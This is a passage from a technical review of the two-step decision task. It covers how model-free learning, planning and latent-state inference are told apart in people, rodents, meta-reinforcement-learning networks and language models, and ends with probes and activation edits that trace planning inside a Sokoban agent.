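It will probably switch to B, because B usually leads to b. The table shows each learner's chance of repeating its first choice after each kind of trial, calculated with the same formula as for the Q-learning rats, with β set to 5.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 78% | 62% |
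| Rare transition, reward | 78% | 38% |
| Common transition, no reward | 22% | 38% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 22% | 62% |

Only reward matters to the model-free learner. For the model-based learner, the effect of reward reverses after a rare transition, which statisticians call an *interaction* between reward and transition. The standard analysis estimates both effects with a logistic regression:

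ln(p / (1 − p)) = c₀ + c₁r + c₂t + c₃(r × t)

Here p is the probability of repeating the first choice, r is 1 after a reward and −1 otherwise, and t is 1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. A positive c₁ is the usual sign of model-free learning, and a positive c₃ is the usual sign of planning.

Daw and colleagues found both. The effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 volunteers and the interaction in 10, including 7 who showed both. The researchers also fitted a hybrid model, which chooses by a weighted average of the two sets of values:

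Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the volunteers fell between 0.29 and 0.59. Most people therefore seemed to mix the strategies, giving somewhat more weight to the model-free one.

Using brain scans taken during the task, Daw and colleagues found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens, reflected model-based predictions as well as model-free ones. The model-based part was stronger in volunteers whose choices showed more planning. It was also less expected, because neuroscientists had associated these prediction errors with model-free learning. The scans measure blood oxygen, which depends on several kinds of neural activity, so the model-based part of the signal need not have come from dopamine.

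### A task that hardly pays for planning

Planning earns almost no extra reward in the original task. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a model-free learner and a planner, each with the settings that earned it the most reward. The model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than a player who made the first choice at random and learned only which symbol to pick in the second state. Random choices at both steps would have been rewarded on 50% of trials.

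This makes the task a poor test of whether someone can plan, because a player who notices that planning isn't worth the effort may reasonably choose not to do it. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* provides evidence that this happens. Participants' mouse movements showed that they often knew which second state was coming, but they did not use this knowledge in their first choice. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that people plan more or less depending on what the task demands.

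Animals are even less willing to use a demanding strategy for no gain, and often pick the same side every time. Researchers who wanted to use the task with animals therefore had to make planning earn more reward. Akam and colleagues analysed a simplified version with three changes. The common transition occurs 80% of the time, each second state offers a single action, and the two states give rewards on 80% and 20% of visits, with these rates swapping every 50 trials. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. A player who always knew which state was better would earn one on 68%, so the planner was close to the limit.

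### How a model-free learner comes to look like a planner

The simplified task rewards planning, but it makes the standard analysis unreliable. When Akam and colleagues ran their model-free learner on it, the learner's choices showed a strong interaction between reward and transition, even though this learner updates its values the same way after common and rare transitions.

The explanation is the learner's action values at the start of the trial. When it strongly prefers one action, that action is usually the correct one (the one that usually leads to the more rewarding state). When it picks the wrong action, the two values are often close, so its preference is weak and it is less likely to repeat the choice.

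Right and wrong choices also produce each combination of transition and reward at different rates. Suppose that state a currently gives a reward 80% of the time and state b 20%, so A is the right choice. A player who chooses A gets a reward after a common transition on 64% of trials (0.8 × 0.8) and after a rare transition on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). For a player who chooses B, both figures are 16%. A reward after a common transition is therefore four times as likely with the right choice, while a reward after a rare transition is four times as likely with the wrong one.

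Sorting trials by reward and transition thus partly sorts them by whether the learner chose correctly, and so by how strongly it already preferred that action. The learner repeats its choice more often after a rewarded common transition because of this earlier preference, even though it learned just as much from rewards after rare transitions. The effect disappeared when each state gave a reward half the time. In the original task, where transitions and rewards are more random, the effect was statistically detectable but tiny, and Akam and colleagues do not think it undermines the earlier human results.

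The remedy is an extra term in the regression that records whether the previous choice was correct. With this term, the model-free learner's interaction vanished, while the planner's fell by 32% but remained clearly positive. When payoffs drifted instead of switching in blocks, a yes-or-no term left some of the false effect, so the term had to reflect how much better the better state currently was. The new term and the interaction are correlated, so separating them reliably may take more data.

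*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reproduces the problem with fixed payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2 and removes it with two different terms, one for the first choice and one for the second state. The problem also depends on how often the payoffs change. In a 250-trial version, a model-free learner showed the false interaction when the payoffs had a 2% chance of swapping on each trial, but not when the chance was 20%. Two experiments with the same transitions and the same pair of payoffs can therefore need different analyses.

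Planners' choices also depend on such details. Suppose that both states give a reward 80% of the time and that a planner with a learning rate of 0.5 values each at 0.8. A reward raises a state's value by only 0.1, but a missing reward lowers it by 0.4. With the original transition probabilities, A's lead over B is 0.4 times the difference between the values of a and b. After the planner chooses A and makes a common transition, A's lead becomes 0.04 with a reward and −0.16 without one. After a rare transition, it becomes −0.04 with a reward and 0.16 without one. If rewarded and unrewarded trials are weighted equally, the planner is more likely to switch after common transitions, so it shows an effect of transition that neither standard pattern includes. Feher da Silva and Hare found that this happens whenever the two states' reward probabilities do not add up to 1.

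### Strategies that pass without looking ahead

The extra regression term works for a learner that keeps one value for A and one for B. Akam and colleagues also tested two learners that exploit a regularity in the task. If state b has just paid off, B is probably the better first choice, however the player got there. This relationship holds even when the payoffs swap, so a learner can store it as a fixed rule.

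The *reward-as-cue* learner treats how one trial ended (in a or b, with or without a reward) as a cue for the next, and uses ordinary model-free learning to find the best action after each of the four cues. It learns to choose A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. In the diagnostic trial, where A led to b by the rare route and earned a reward, it switches to B, as a planner would. It shows the interaction even after the correction, although it has only memorised a response to each cue.

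Within a block, this rule picks the right action 80% of the time, which yields a reward on just over 60% of trials. That is slightly better than the standard model-free learner and worse than the planner. The strategy is also fairly easy to detect with a regression that includes several earlier trials. The reward-as-cue learner uses only the latest trial, whereas a planner's choices depend on events several trials back, with an influence that fades gradually.

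The second strategy, latent-state inference, is much harder to expose because it combines evidence over many trials. The learner assumes that one of two hidden conditions holds, either "a pays better" or "b pays better", and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If it starts with no opinion and gets a reward in b, its probability that b pays better becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

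It lowers this slightly, to about 0.79, to allow for a 1 in 50 chance that the payoffs have just swapped. Then it follows a fixed rule, usually choosing B when b is probably better and A when a is probably better. It never predicts where A or B will lead or compares their values.

With the best settings, this learner earned about as much as the planner. Its choices also showed the interaction and the gradual influence of earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting both models and comparing how well they predicted the choices. In simulated data from ten sessions of 10,000 trials each, the difference was small but reliable. A person usually plays about 200 trials, and neither model is likely to describe a real person exactly. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues needed dopamine recordings to tell the two apart in mice.

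A learner has to experience many swaps before it can discover the regularity. Akam and colleagues therefore doubt that latent-state inference explains most of the human results, which came from short sessions with instructions about the transitions. Highly trained animals and artificial networks that practise for many thousands of episodes have far more opportunity to learn the regularity. People may also learn it with extensive practice. A demanding second task normally reduces the planning pattern in people's choices, but the pattern persists after long practice. Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may have replaced planning with learned responses to hidden conditions.

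One could call latent-state inference a kind of planning, since the learner represents something about how the world works. Akam and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred and compare the strategy to the successor representation, which also approximates planning with less computation. But the two strategies would behave differently if the transitions changed. If A began to lead mostly to b, and B to a, a planner could correct its predictions of where A and B lead and use them immediately. The latent-state learner would still choose B whenever it believed b was better, and would usually end up in a.

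### Planners that look model-free

The opposite mistake is to treat an effect of reward as proof of model-free learning. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners that had misunderstood the task. One type believed that a particular first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed it. Another used a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. A person might learn this way after deciding that rare transitions were flukes.

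The second type shows how the error arises. If all values start at 0.5 and the planner chooses A, a reward after a common transition raises the value of a to 0.9, which puts A ahead of B by 0.16. A reward after a rare transition raises the value of b only to 0.6, which puts A behind by 0.04. On average, a reward therefore makes this planner more likely to repeat its choice, and by the same arithmetic a missing reward makes it less likely to. As a result, the standard regression shows an effect of reward as well as an interaction. When Feher da Silva and Hare fitted the hybrid model to the choices of both types of planner, the results wrongly indicated that the planners were partly model-free.

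They also tested whether real people made such mistakes. In a post titled *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they write that participants in an earlier experiment had behaved in ways that neither strategy could explain, apparently because they misunderstood the task. The researchers then replaced the abstract instructions with a story about either a magic carpet or a spaceship, which gave physical reasons for the events, including the rare transitions. They kept the transition and reward probabilities from the original task.

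The median model-based weight rose to 0.76 in the carpet version and 0.79 in the spaceship version, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. Reward still had some effect in the spaceship group, but it did not look model-free. In this version, different first-stage pictures could have the same meaning, and a reward affected the next choice about equally whether or not the pictures changed. A learner that only strengthens its response to a picture should not transfer what it learned to a different one.

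*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) concludes that people given detailed instructions show little or no simple model-free influence. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 45 people in two groups. When other researchers gave the carpet instructions to 59 people, they again found a mixture of strategies, and excluding those who had failed a comprehension question made no real difference. The simulation results are more secure than the claim about people in general. They show that a planner with a wrong model can produce an effect of reward, so that effect alone is weak evidence of model-free learning.

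### Planning whole sequences of actions

A planner that understands the task could also look model-free. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) proposed that people join actions that often occur together into sequences and then choose between whole sequences by planning. On this view, which *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) develops further, a habit is a chain of actions that runs to its end once started and does not require stored model-free values.

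Suppose a player decides in advance to choose A and then the left-hand symbol. A rare transition leads to b, but the player presses left anyway and wins a coin. If the player notes only that this sequence led to a coin, the player will favour it next time and so choose A again. To the experimenter this looks like model-free learning, because a reward after a rare transition has made the player more likely to choose A.

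In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) noticed that this explanation depends on how the game displays its payoffs. When every win produces the same picture of money, a player can easily ignore the route. They changed the payoffs to between −5 and 5 points and gave each route its own final screen. In simulations of this version, planners that used sequences no longer showed an effect of reward. But among the 96 people who played it, the chance of repeating the first choice rose with every extra point.

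People also showed evidence of using action sequences. After a reward, those who repeated their first action tended to repeat the second too, even when they had reached a different state, and they did so unusually fast. Morris and Cushman conclude that people use both mechanisms.

The second experiment is more persuasive because its rare transitions gave a planner no information about which first choice was better. Both first choices had a 20% chance of leading to the same red state, where both actions gave the same reward. A planner's next first choice should therefore not depend on the result there, but the 197 people in the analysis were more likely to repeat their first choice after a good one.

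This is also the best available reply to the idea that all behaviour that looks model-free comes from planners who misunderstand the task. People could produce the effect by planning only if they held a specific false belief, such as that one first choice was more likely to lead to the red state. Morris and Cushman excluded 84 people who said they did not believe that both first choices were equally likely to lead there, or that both actions in the red state paid the same. People's later reports may not match what they believed while playing, but some real model-free learning is now a more likely explanation than sequences or simple misunderstandings.

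### Choices that fit neither strategy

The hybrid model describes every player with a weight between two strategies, so unrelated behaviour can look like a change in planning. Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, found an example in data from a large group of people who had also answered psychiatric questionnaires. An earlier analysis had concluded that people with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts planned less.

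Kastner and colleagues instead counted every short sequence of choices and checked which ones were more common in people with higher scores. In the most prominent sequence, people chose A, reached a by the common route, received a reward, and then switched to B. This is odd because a planner and a model-free learner would both tend to stay with A.

They then simulated people who shared the same planning and learning parameters and differed only in how often they made these odd switches. In 86% of the simulated datasets, the hybrid model's estimates of planning were significantly lower for people with higher scores, although no such difference existed. The original finding may therefore reflect a tendency to make odd switches rather than a weakness in planning.

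The hybrid model also leaves out curiosity. Because payoffs drift, a player may try a neglected symbol to find out what it now pays. In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) fitted four sets of human data with a model in which players value information as well as reward. It described the carpet and spaceship groups better than the hybrid model did, and the other two groups about equally well. Roughly half of the participants seemed to value information, though the new model did not fully reproduce how they explored.

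### Designing a version that can separate the strategies

Simulations run before an experiment would reveal most of these problems. A researcher can first work out how much reward each strategy earns at its best settings, since a learner has little reason to plan if a simpler strategy earns as much. The comparison has to include the strategies that imitate planning, because the simplified task gives a learner a good reason to abandon simple model-free learning but no reason to prefer planning to latent-state inference.

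The researcher should then simulate every rival strategy on the same task, with the same payoffs, rate of change and number of trials, and run the planned analysis on the simulated choices. The rivals should include model-free learners that credit the first choice in different ways, both strategies that exploit hidden conditions, planners with wrong models, planners that use sequences, and players who make occasional odd choices. If two rivals give the same result, the experiment cannot distinguish them, and it is better to find that out before collecting data.

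Model fitting should also be tested on simulated players whose strategies are known. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated 200 players with randomly chosen settings in a new version of the task, to see whether fitting could separate the strategies even though they repeated choices at similar rates. Such a test covers only the strategies that are simulated. Fitting the hybrid model could recover the right weight for every mixture of the two standard strategies and still give a misleading weight for a planner who thinks one symbol is unlucky.

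Resolving some ambiguities requires changing the task. Varying the size of the point rewards and giving each route its own final screen make planned sequences easier to recognise. Adding a rare state that both first choices lead to equally often isolates model-free learning. With human players, clear explanations and comprehension questions reduce the number who plan with a confused understanding of the task, but may also encourage people to plan more than they otherwise would.

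To guard against latent-state inference, Akam and colleagues suggest sometimes reversing the transitions, so that A leads mostly to b and B mostly to a. A reward in b then no longer implies that B is the better choice. A planner that tracks the transitions can adapt, but its choices will also look different. In their simulations, a planner that updated its transition estimates too quickly showed larger effects of reward and transition and a smaller interaction, so the standard pattern would no longer be the right sign of planning.

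Reversing the transitions makes planning harder to imitate, but not impossible. There are now four hidden conditions, since either state can have the higher expected reward and A can lead mostly to either state. With enough practice, a learner could infer which condition holds and store the right response to each: A when it usually leads to the better state, and B otherwise. A stricter test for a highly trained learner is to reverse the transitions for the first time after training, and to let the learner see where each action now leads before any reward is at stake. A planner could use that information on its next choice, whereas a learner that relies on stored responses would not have one for the new condition.

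## What networks trained on the two-step task learned

The best-studied artificial learner on the two-step task is the same kind of recurrent network that learned to play two-armed bandits with frozen weights. In 2016, Wang and colleagues trained one on the task to test whether model-free training could produce a network that behaves like a planner.

### A planner's choices from model-free training

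The network had 48 memory units and learned by an actor-critic method. Each first choice led to its usual second state 75% of the time. One of the two second states gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and the researchers picked the better state at random for every ten-trial episode. With its weights frozen, the trained network repeated and switched its first choices just as a planner would, though the researchers acknowledged that Akam and colleagues had offered other explanations for such a pattern. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers withheld the reward from its inputs.

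Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) used a more demanding version in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. Common transitions now occurred 80% of the time, and the payoffs had a 2.5% chance of switching on every trial, so the network had to keep track of which state was better. After 10,000 training episodes of 100 trials each, the network's choices again matched a planner's. Eight networks trained from different random starting points gave similar results.

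The researchers then measured how each of the last five trials affected the next choice. The results resembled those from rats on the same task, and the researchers concluded that this ruled out an alternative, model-free mechanism. The simulations by Akam and colleagues showed that this kind of analysis can rule out the reward-as-cue learner but not latent-state inference.

### What the matching prediction errors show

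Wang and colleagues calculated prediction errors from the value estimates that the network's critic produced at every step, and compared them with the errors of a model-based and a model-free learner given the same trials. The model-based learner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.89). The researchers then removed from the model-free learner's errors everything that the model-based errors could predict, and the remainder accounted for almost none of the variation (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷). Because the two learners' errors are partly correlated, the second result means only that the model-free errors explained almost nothing beyond what the model-based errors already explained.

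The match is weak evidence of planning because of how the model-based reference learner worked. Instead of learning each second state's value gradually, it kept a probability p that state a was currently the better one and updated it by Bayes' rule. Its expected reward in a was

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

When p is 0.75, the agent expects a reward of 0.7, so receiving a reward of 1 produces a prediction error of 0.3. A latent-state learner with the same belief would have the same expectation and error, even if it never looked ahead before choosing.

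The errors also come from the critic, whose output the actor does not use. An accurate critic predicts how much reward the agent will get under its current policy, regardless of how the actor chooses actions. The match therefore shows that the network tracks which state is better, but not how it uses that information to choose an action.

Wang and colleagues also used the network's prediction errors as a model of dopamine. They simulated an experiment in which monkeys looked at one of two targets, only one of which brought juice at any given time. After a monkey found that one target's payoff had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had experienced the new payoff there. The network's prediction errors changed in the same way. Its recurrent activity formed clusters according to which target was rewarded, and moved from one cluster to the other when the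 rewarded target switched. This is fairly direct evidence of latent-state inference in a network of the same design, on a task that needs no planning.

In another simulation, the network chose between a lever that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky lever that sometimes gave 4. In earlier experiments, blocking dopamine when a lever delivered food made rats choose that lever less, and stimulating dopamine when the risky lever gave no food made them choose it more. Wang and colleagues modified the network so that its actor received the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. Raising or lowering that input shifted the network's choices in the same directions as the rats', even though its weights were frozen.

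Editing the prediction error can change a network's behaviour immediately if the network uses that error as information about recent rewards. In the network of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, the recurrent part learned about rewards from its observations instead, and a simulated burst of dopamine at the outcome had no effect on the first-step choice in the next trial. Before interpreting such an edit, a researcher needs to know which source of reward information the network uses.

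### Latent-state inference in the same kind of network

In a conference abstract, *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) examined the activity of recurrent networks trained on the task. The activity fell into groups according to which second state the networks had reached and whether they had received a reward. A reward-as-cue learner would need only these four groups. Within each group, however, the activity lay along a curve, and its position on the curve roughly matched the probability of each action. The networks had therefore kept some information from earlier trials.

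Several kinds of model were fitted to the networks' action probabilities. Planning and latent-state inference both fitted well overall, but only latent-state inference predicted probabilities that agreed with the networks' from trial to trial. The longer a network trained, the closer it came to latent-state inference.

Individual trials can distinguish a standard planner from a latent-state learner because the two react differently to surprises. Suppose a preference runs from −1 (state a is certainly better) to 1 (state b is certainly better). After a reward in b, a standard planner moves its preference a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, here 30%. A latent-state learner uses Bayes' rule, here assuming that the better state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and ignoring the chance that the better state switches. The table shows how much a reward in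 b changes each learner's preference.

| Preference before the reward | Change in the planner | Change in the latent-state learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| −0.9 | +0.57 | +0.25 |

The planner updates more when a reward is more surprising. The latent-state learner updates less, because when its estimate already strongly favors a, it treats a reward in b as probably due to chance. Sorting trials only by reward and transition averages over these differences.

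The same group later published a fuller test in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025), which trained five networks with the same 48-unit design as Wang's. The networks earned a reward on 64% of trials, compared with 68% for a player who always knows the right action. When the researchers plotted each preference against how much it changed on the next trial, the networks resembled a latent-state learner and not the standard planners. The resemblance was imperfect because two trials that began with the same preference could end with slightly different ones, depending on earlier events. Before training had converged, the networks resembled none of the known models.

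### What "model-based" means in these results

The two sets of findings are compatible, because the planner that matched Wang's network was not the kind of planner that Ji-An and colleagues rejected. Theirs learned the second states' values gradually, while Wang's used Bayesian beliefs. With p at 0.75, Wang's planner expects a reward of 0.7 in a and 0.3 in b, so it evaluates the first choices as follows:

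- Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
- Q(B) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

For any belief, A's lead over B is 0.48 × (2p − 1). A latent-state learner can skip this calculation and prefer A in proportion to 2p − 1. If β is adjusted to compensate for the factor of 0.48, this learner and one that does the calculation choose A with exactly the same probability on every trial, so their choices on this task can't distinguish them, however many trials are run.

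Wang and colleagues called the network's behaviour "model-based" because it took the structure of the task into account. These experiments do not show whether the network did so by predicting the consequences of A and B and then comparing them. Latent-state inference without look-ahead is the simpler explanation. The transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training, so training could build the rule "choose B when b is better" into the weights, and the network would have gained nothing by working out where B leads.

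In bandit experiments from 2016, Wang and colleagues trained some of these networks on levers whose payoff probabilities always added up to 1, so a result on one lever was also evidence about the other. These networks did better on such levers than networks trained on independent levers, but worse when the levers were independent. They had learned to exploit a regularity in their training tasks, and this method did not carry over to tasks with a different structure.

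Representing the transitions is more useful to a network when they change during training. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, changed them while training an agent made of two recurrent networks. One network controlled the agent's actions. Training penalized it for departing from the other network's choices and kept that other network as simple as possible. Under carefully chosen settings, the controlling network showed the planner's pattern and the simpler one showed the model-free pattern. Removing the controlling network shifted the agent's behaviour away from the planner's pattern.

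Under other settings, either network could show either pattern or a mixture, so the design did not determine which pattern each network showed. The controlling network may not have been planning. A cue signalled each reversal of the transitions, so the network could instead have learned a response for each combination of cue and better state.

### Reading a strategy from a tiny network

Fitting a list of known models can only identify the best one on the list. Ji-An and colleagues developed a method that does not require knowing the strategy beforehand. They train a very small recurrent network to predict one individual's next choice from its previous action, the state it reached and whether it received a reward. The network usually has only one to four memory units, so it carries only that many numbers from one trial to the next.

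A graph can show the whole strategy of a network with a single unit. The horizontal axis is the current preference, ln(P(A)/P(B)), and the vertical axis is how much the preference changes on the next trial. Each combination of action, second state and reward has its own curve. Where a curve crosses zero, trials of that kind leave the preference unchanged. A standard learner that corrects a fixed fraction of its error produces straight lines, and a Bayesian learner produces curved ones. For networks with more units, the researchers plot arrows showing how the units' values change together, or summarise the changes with a regression.

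To check the method, they simulated learners with known strategies. The tiny networks predicted these learners' choices as well as the true models did, and the best network had the same number of changing quantities as the true model. The researchers then applied the method to four sets of two-step data:

- Four rats completed 33,957 trials between them. Networks with two units predicted their choices about as well as any larger network.
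- Ten mice completed 133,974 trials of a similar version. Tiny networks again predicted the animals' choices better than the standard models did.
- Seventeen mice completed 230,237 trials of a version in which the transitions sometimes reversed. Networks with four units did best.
- In the original task, 1,961 people played about 200 trials each. Networks with 5 to 20 units did best, although even those with two to four units beat the standard models with the same number of changing quantities.

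The fitted networks also revealed a strategy that none of the standard models contained. When a rare transition led to a reward, several of the rats and mice became indifferent between the two first-stage options. A planner would have started to prefer the option it had not chosen, while a model-free learner would have favoured the one it had just chosen. Animals that showed more of this indifference tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.62). A standard regression could easily mistake this behaviour for weak planning.

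The method normally needs 500 to 3,000 trials per individual to beat simpler models. For one mouse, the researchers reduced this to 350 by training a larger network on data from many animals, then training a tiny network to copy its predictions for that mouse.

An artificial agent can play as many trials as the researcher can run, so data would rarely be a problem. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it could be used on a commercial model whose weights are secret. The number of units the tiny network needs would also indicate how much information about past trials affects the agent's decisions. The tiny network is unnecessary if a researcher can read the agent's action probabilities directly, and Ji-An and colleagues plotted their 48-unit networks without one.

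But a tiny network describes how choices depend on past events, and different computations can produce the same dependence. It would therefore give the same graph for Wang's Bayesian planner and for a latent-state learner that never looks ahead. It also cannot reliably predict what the agent would do in conditions missing from the data, such as the first time the transitions reverse. Ji-An and colleagues add that the method may be hard to extend to more complex tasks.

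### Language models on the two-step task

The first tests of language models used the standard comparison of repeated and switched choices. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) gave GPT-3 a version of the two-step task in which a spaceship travelled to planet X or planet Y and the player traded with aliens for treasure. The ship reached the chosen planet 70% of the time. Over 200 games of 20 trials, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice after a rare transition led to treasure, and more likely to do so after a rare transition led to junk. Binz and Schulz interpreted this as model-based learning.

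*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 35 language models. Larger models showed more of the planner's pattern, and GPT-4 showed more of it than people did. In five models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the planning score by 65%, and asking the model to identify the relevant principles first raised it by 119%. These results are mainly of historical interest because far more capable models have replaced all those tested.

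The spaceship story also made the planner's pattern easy to produce. Each option was named after the planet it usually led to, so a model that found treasure on planet Y could choose planet Y next time by repeating the name. It would then switch options after a rewarded rare transition without learning or using the transition probabilities.

A model may also have read about the task. Many papers explain that a planner switches after a rare transition leads to a reward, and a model that recognises the task could follow that description. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that generating trials by program reduces the risk that a model has seen the test before. This prevents the model from memorising particular trials, but it could still know which answer psychologists associate with planning.

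Twenty trials are also too few to identify a strategy from a single game. They give a model 19 opportunities to repeat or switch, of which about six follow a rare transition, and only about three of those follow a reward. Combining 200 games makes the average pattern clear, but because every game starts afresh, the data contain little evidence about how a model weighs events from many trials ago or whether its strategy changes with practice. The average could also be misleading if a model behaves like a planner in some games and repeats rewarded choices in others.

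Later work has not settled the question. Demircan and colleagues tested Llama on a version of the task without the rare transitions that the usual analysis requires. Several 2026 papers use language models to study how people play the task. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to develop new models of human choices. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a hybrid model in which the balance between planning and model-free learning changes from trial to trial. Such models could be easier to interpret than a tiny network's graphs, and researchers could also fit them to an artificial agent's choices.

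*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The paper argues that any agent performing the two-step task needs a mechanism that evaluates first choices using the transition structure. That requirement is too strong, because an agent without such a mechanism can earn about as much as a planning agent by inferring the latent state. Predicting human choices is also a different task from earning rewards, so Centaur's accuracy would not show how a language model chooses when it tries to earn rewards itself.

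A stronger test of a current model would use an unfamiliar story, option names that do not reveal where they lead, and several hundred trials. It could also include a rare state that both first choices lead to equally often, like the one Morris and Cushman used. A model that had only learned the textbook rule about rare transitions would probably switch its first choice after a reward in that state, although a planner would have no reason to. After many trials, the researcher could reverse the transitions for the first time.

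Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also test whether that reasoning affects the choice. If a model writes that option A usually leads to the better state and then chooses A, the researcher can change the stated destination and let the model continue from the edited text. If the choice changes to fit the edit, the written prediction affected the decision. If not, the model may have chosen without relying on the written prediction, or detected that the edited text contradicted its earlier experience.

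## Planning traced inside a Sokoban agent

Behavioural tests such as the two-step task can show that an agent chooses as a planner would, but a learner that never looks ahead can make the same choices. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network's activity instead. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

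- It forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually reserve the word "planning" for agents with an explicit model of the environment. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way, so their own agent could meet all three conditions even though it has no built-in model. A latent-state learner would fail the second condition because it goes straight from a belief about the task to a stored response.

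### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box moves it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

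The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers is laid out like the board and stores 32 numbers for every square. An update combines a square's numbers with those of its eight neighbours and a coarse summary of the whole board. The network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks, before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

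Guez and colleagues had already noticed that such agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. This is consistent with planning, but other slow computations could also benefit from the extra time.

### Reading arrows off the board

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could record them only after the episode had ended.

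The simplest probe takes the 32 numbers g that one layer holds for one square and computes a score w·g for each of the five possible answers. Each answer has its own list of weights w, for a total of only 160 weights, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. To account for this, the researchers used the F1 score, which is high for a given answer only if the probe finds most of the squares where that answer is correct and is usually right when it gives that answer.

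Probes on the agent's second-layer activity reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four box directions and 0.82 to 0.83 for the agent's own directions. A probe given only the board's contents on the same square scored 0 for three of the four directions in each case. This baseline is easy to beat because one square of the board contains almost no information about the future. A fairer comparison gives both probes a 3-by-3 block of squares. For boxes, the probe on the raw board then scored 0.40 to 0.42, and the probe on the agent's activity scored 0.93 to 0.94. The agent had therefore computed something about its own future that a simple probe could not compute from the surrounding squares.

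Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes could use a layer's activity for the entire board, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan as arrows on a map, with no ordered list of moves that a linear probe can read. Such a map shows where each box will go but not which box the agent will push first.

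### How the arrows change

The arrows after each tick show how the plan develops. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and several can grow at once. The agent also revises its routes. In one level, the first arrows send a box down a short corridor, where it would cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, a longer route replaces them. In another level, the arrows at first send two boxes to the same target. One of them can't reach any other target, and the agent redirects the other box.

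When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions better. They then designed levels in which the benefit of waiting should depend on the length of a corridor. The corridor has a box and a target at its far end, and a second target at its entrance with another box right beside that target. Pushing the second box straight onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. If the agent discovers this problem by tracing a route back from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without waiting. To solve at least half, it had to wait two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14.

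Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of training, testing it after every million. The better a probe could read the arrows, the more extra levels the agent solved by waiting. This is weak evidence by itself, because both measures may simply rise with training. In a more specific comparison, the checkpoints at which waiting improved the arrows were also those at which it helped the agent solve more levels.

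### Edits that send the agent the long way round

To find out whether the agent follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them. They added the probe's own weights for an answer to the activity at a square:

g′ = g + w

This raises the probe's score for that answer from w·g to w·g + |w|², where |w| is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" along the short option. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long option until the agent had set off. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added random vectors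 scaled to a similar length. The table gives the success rates.

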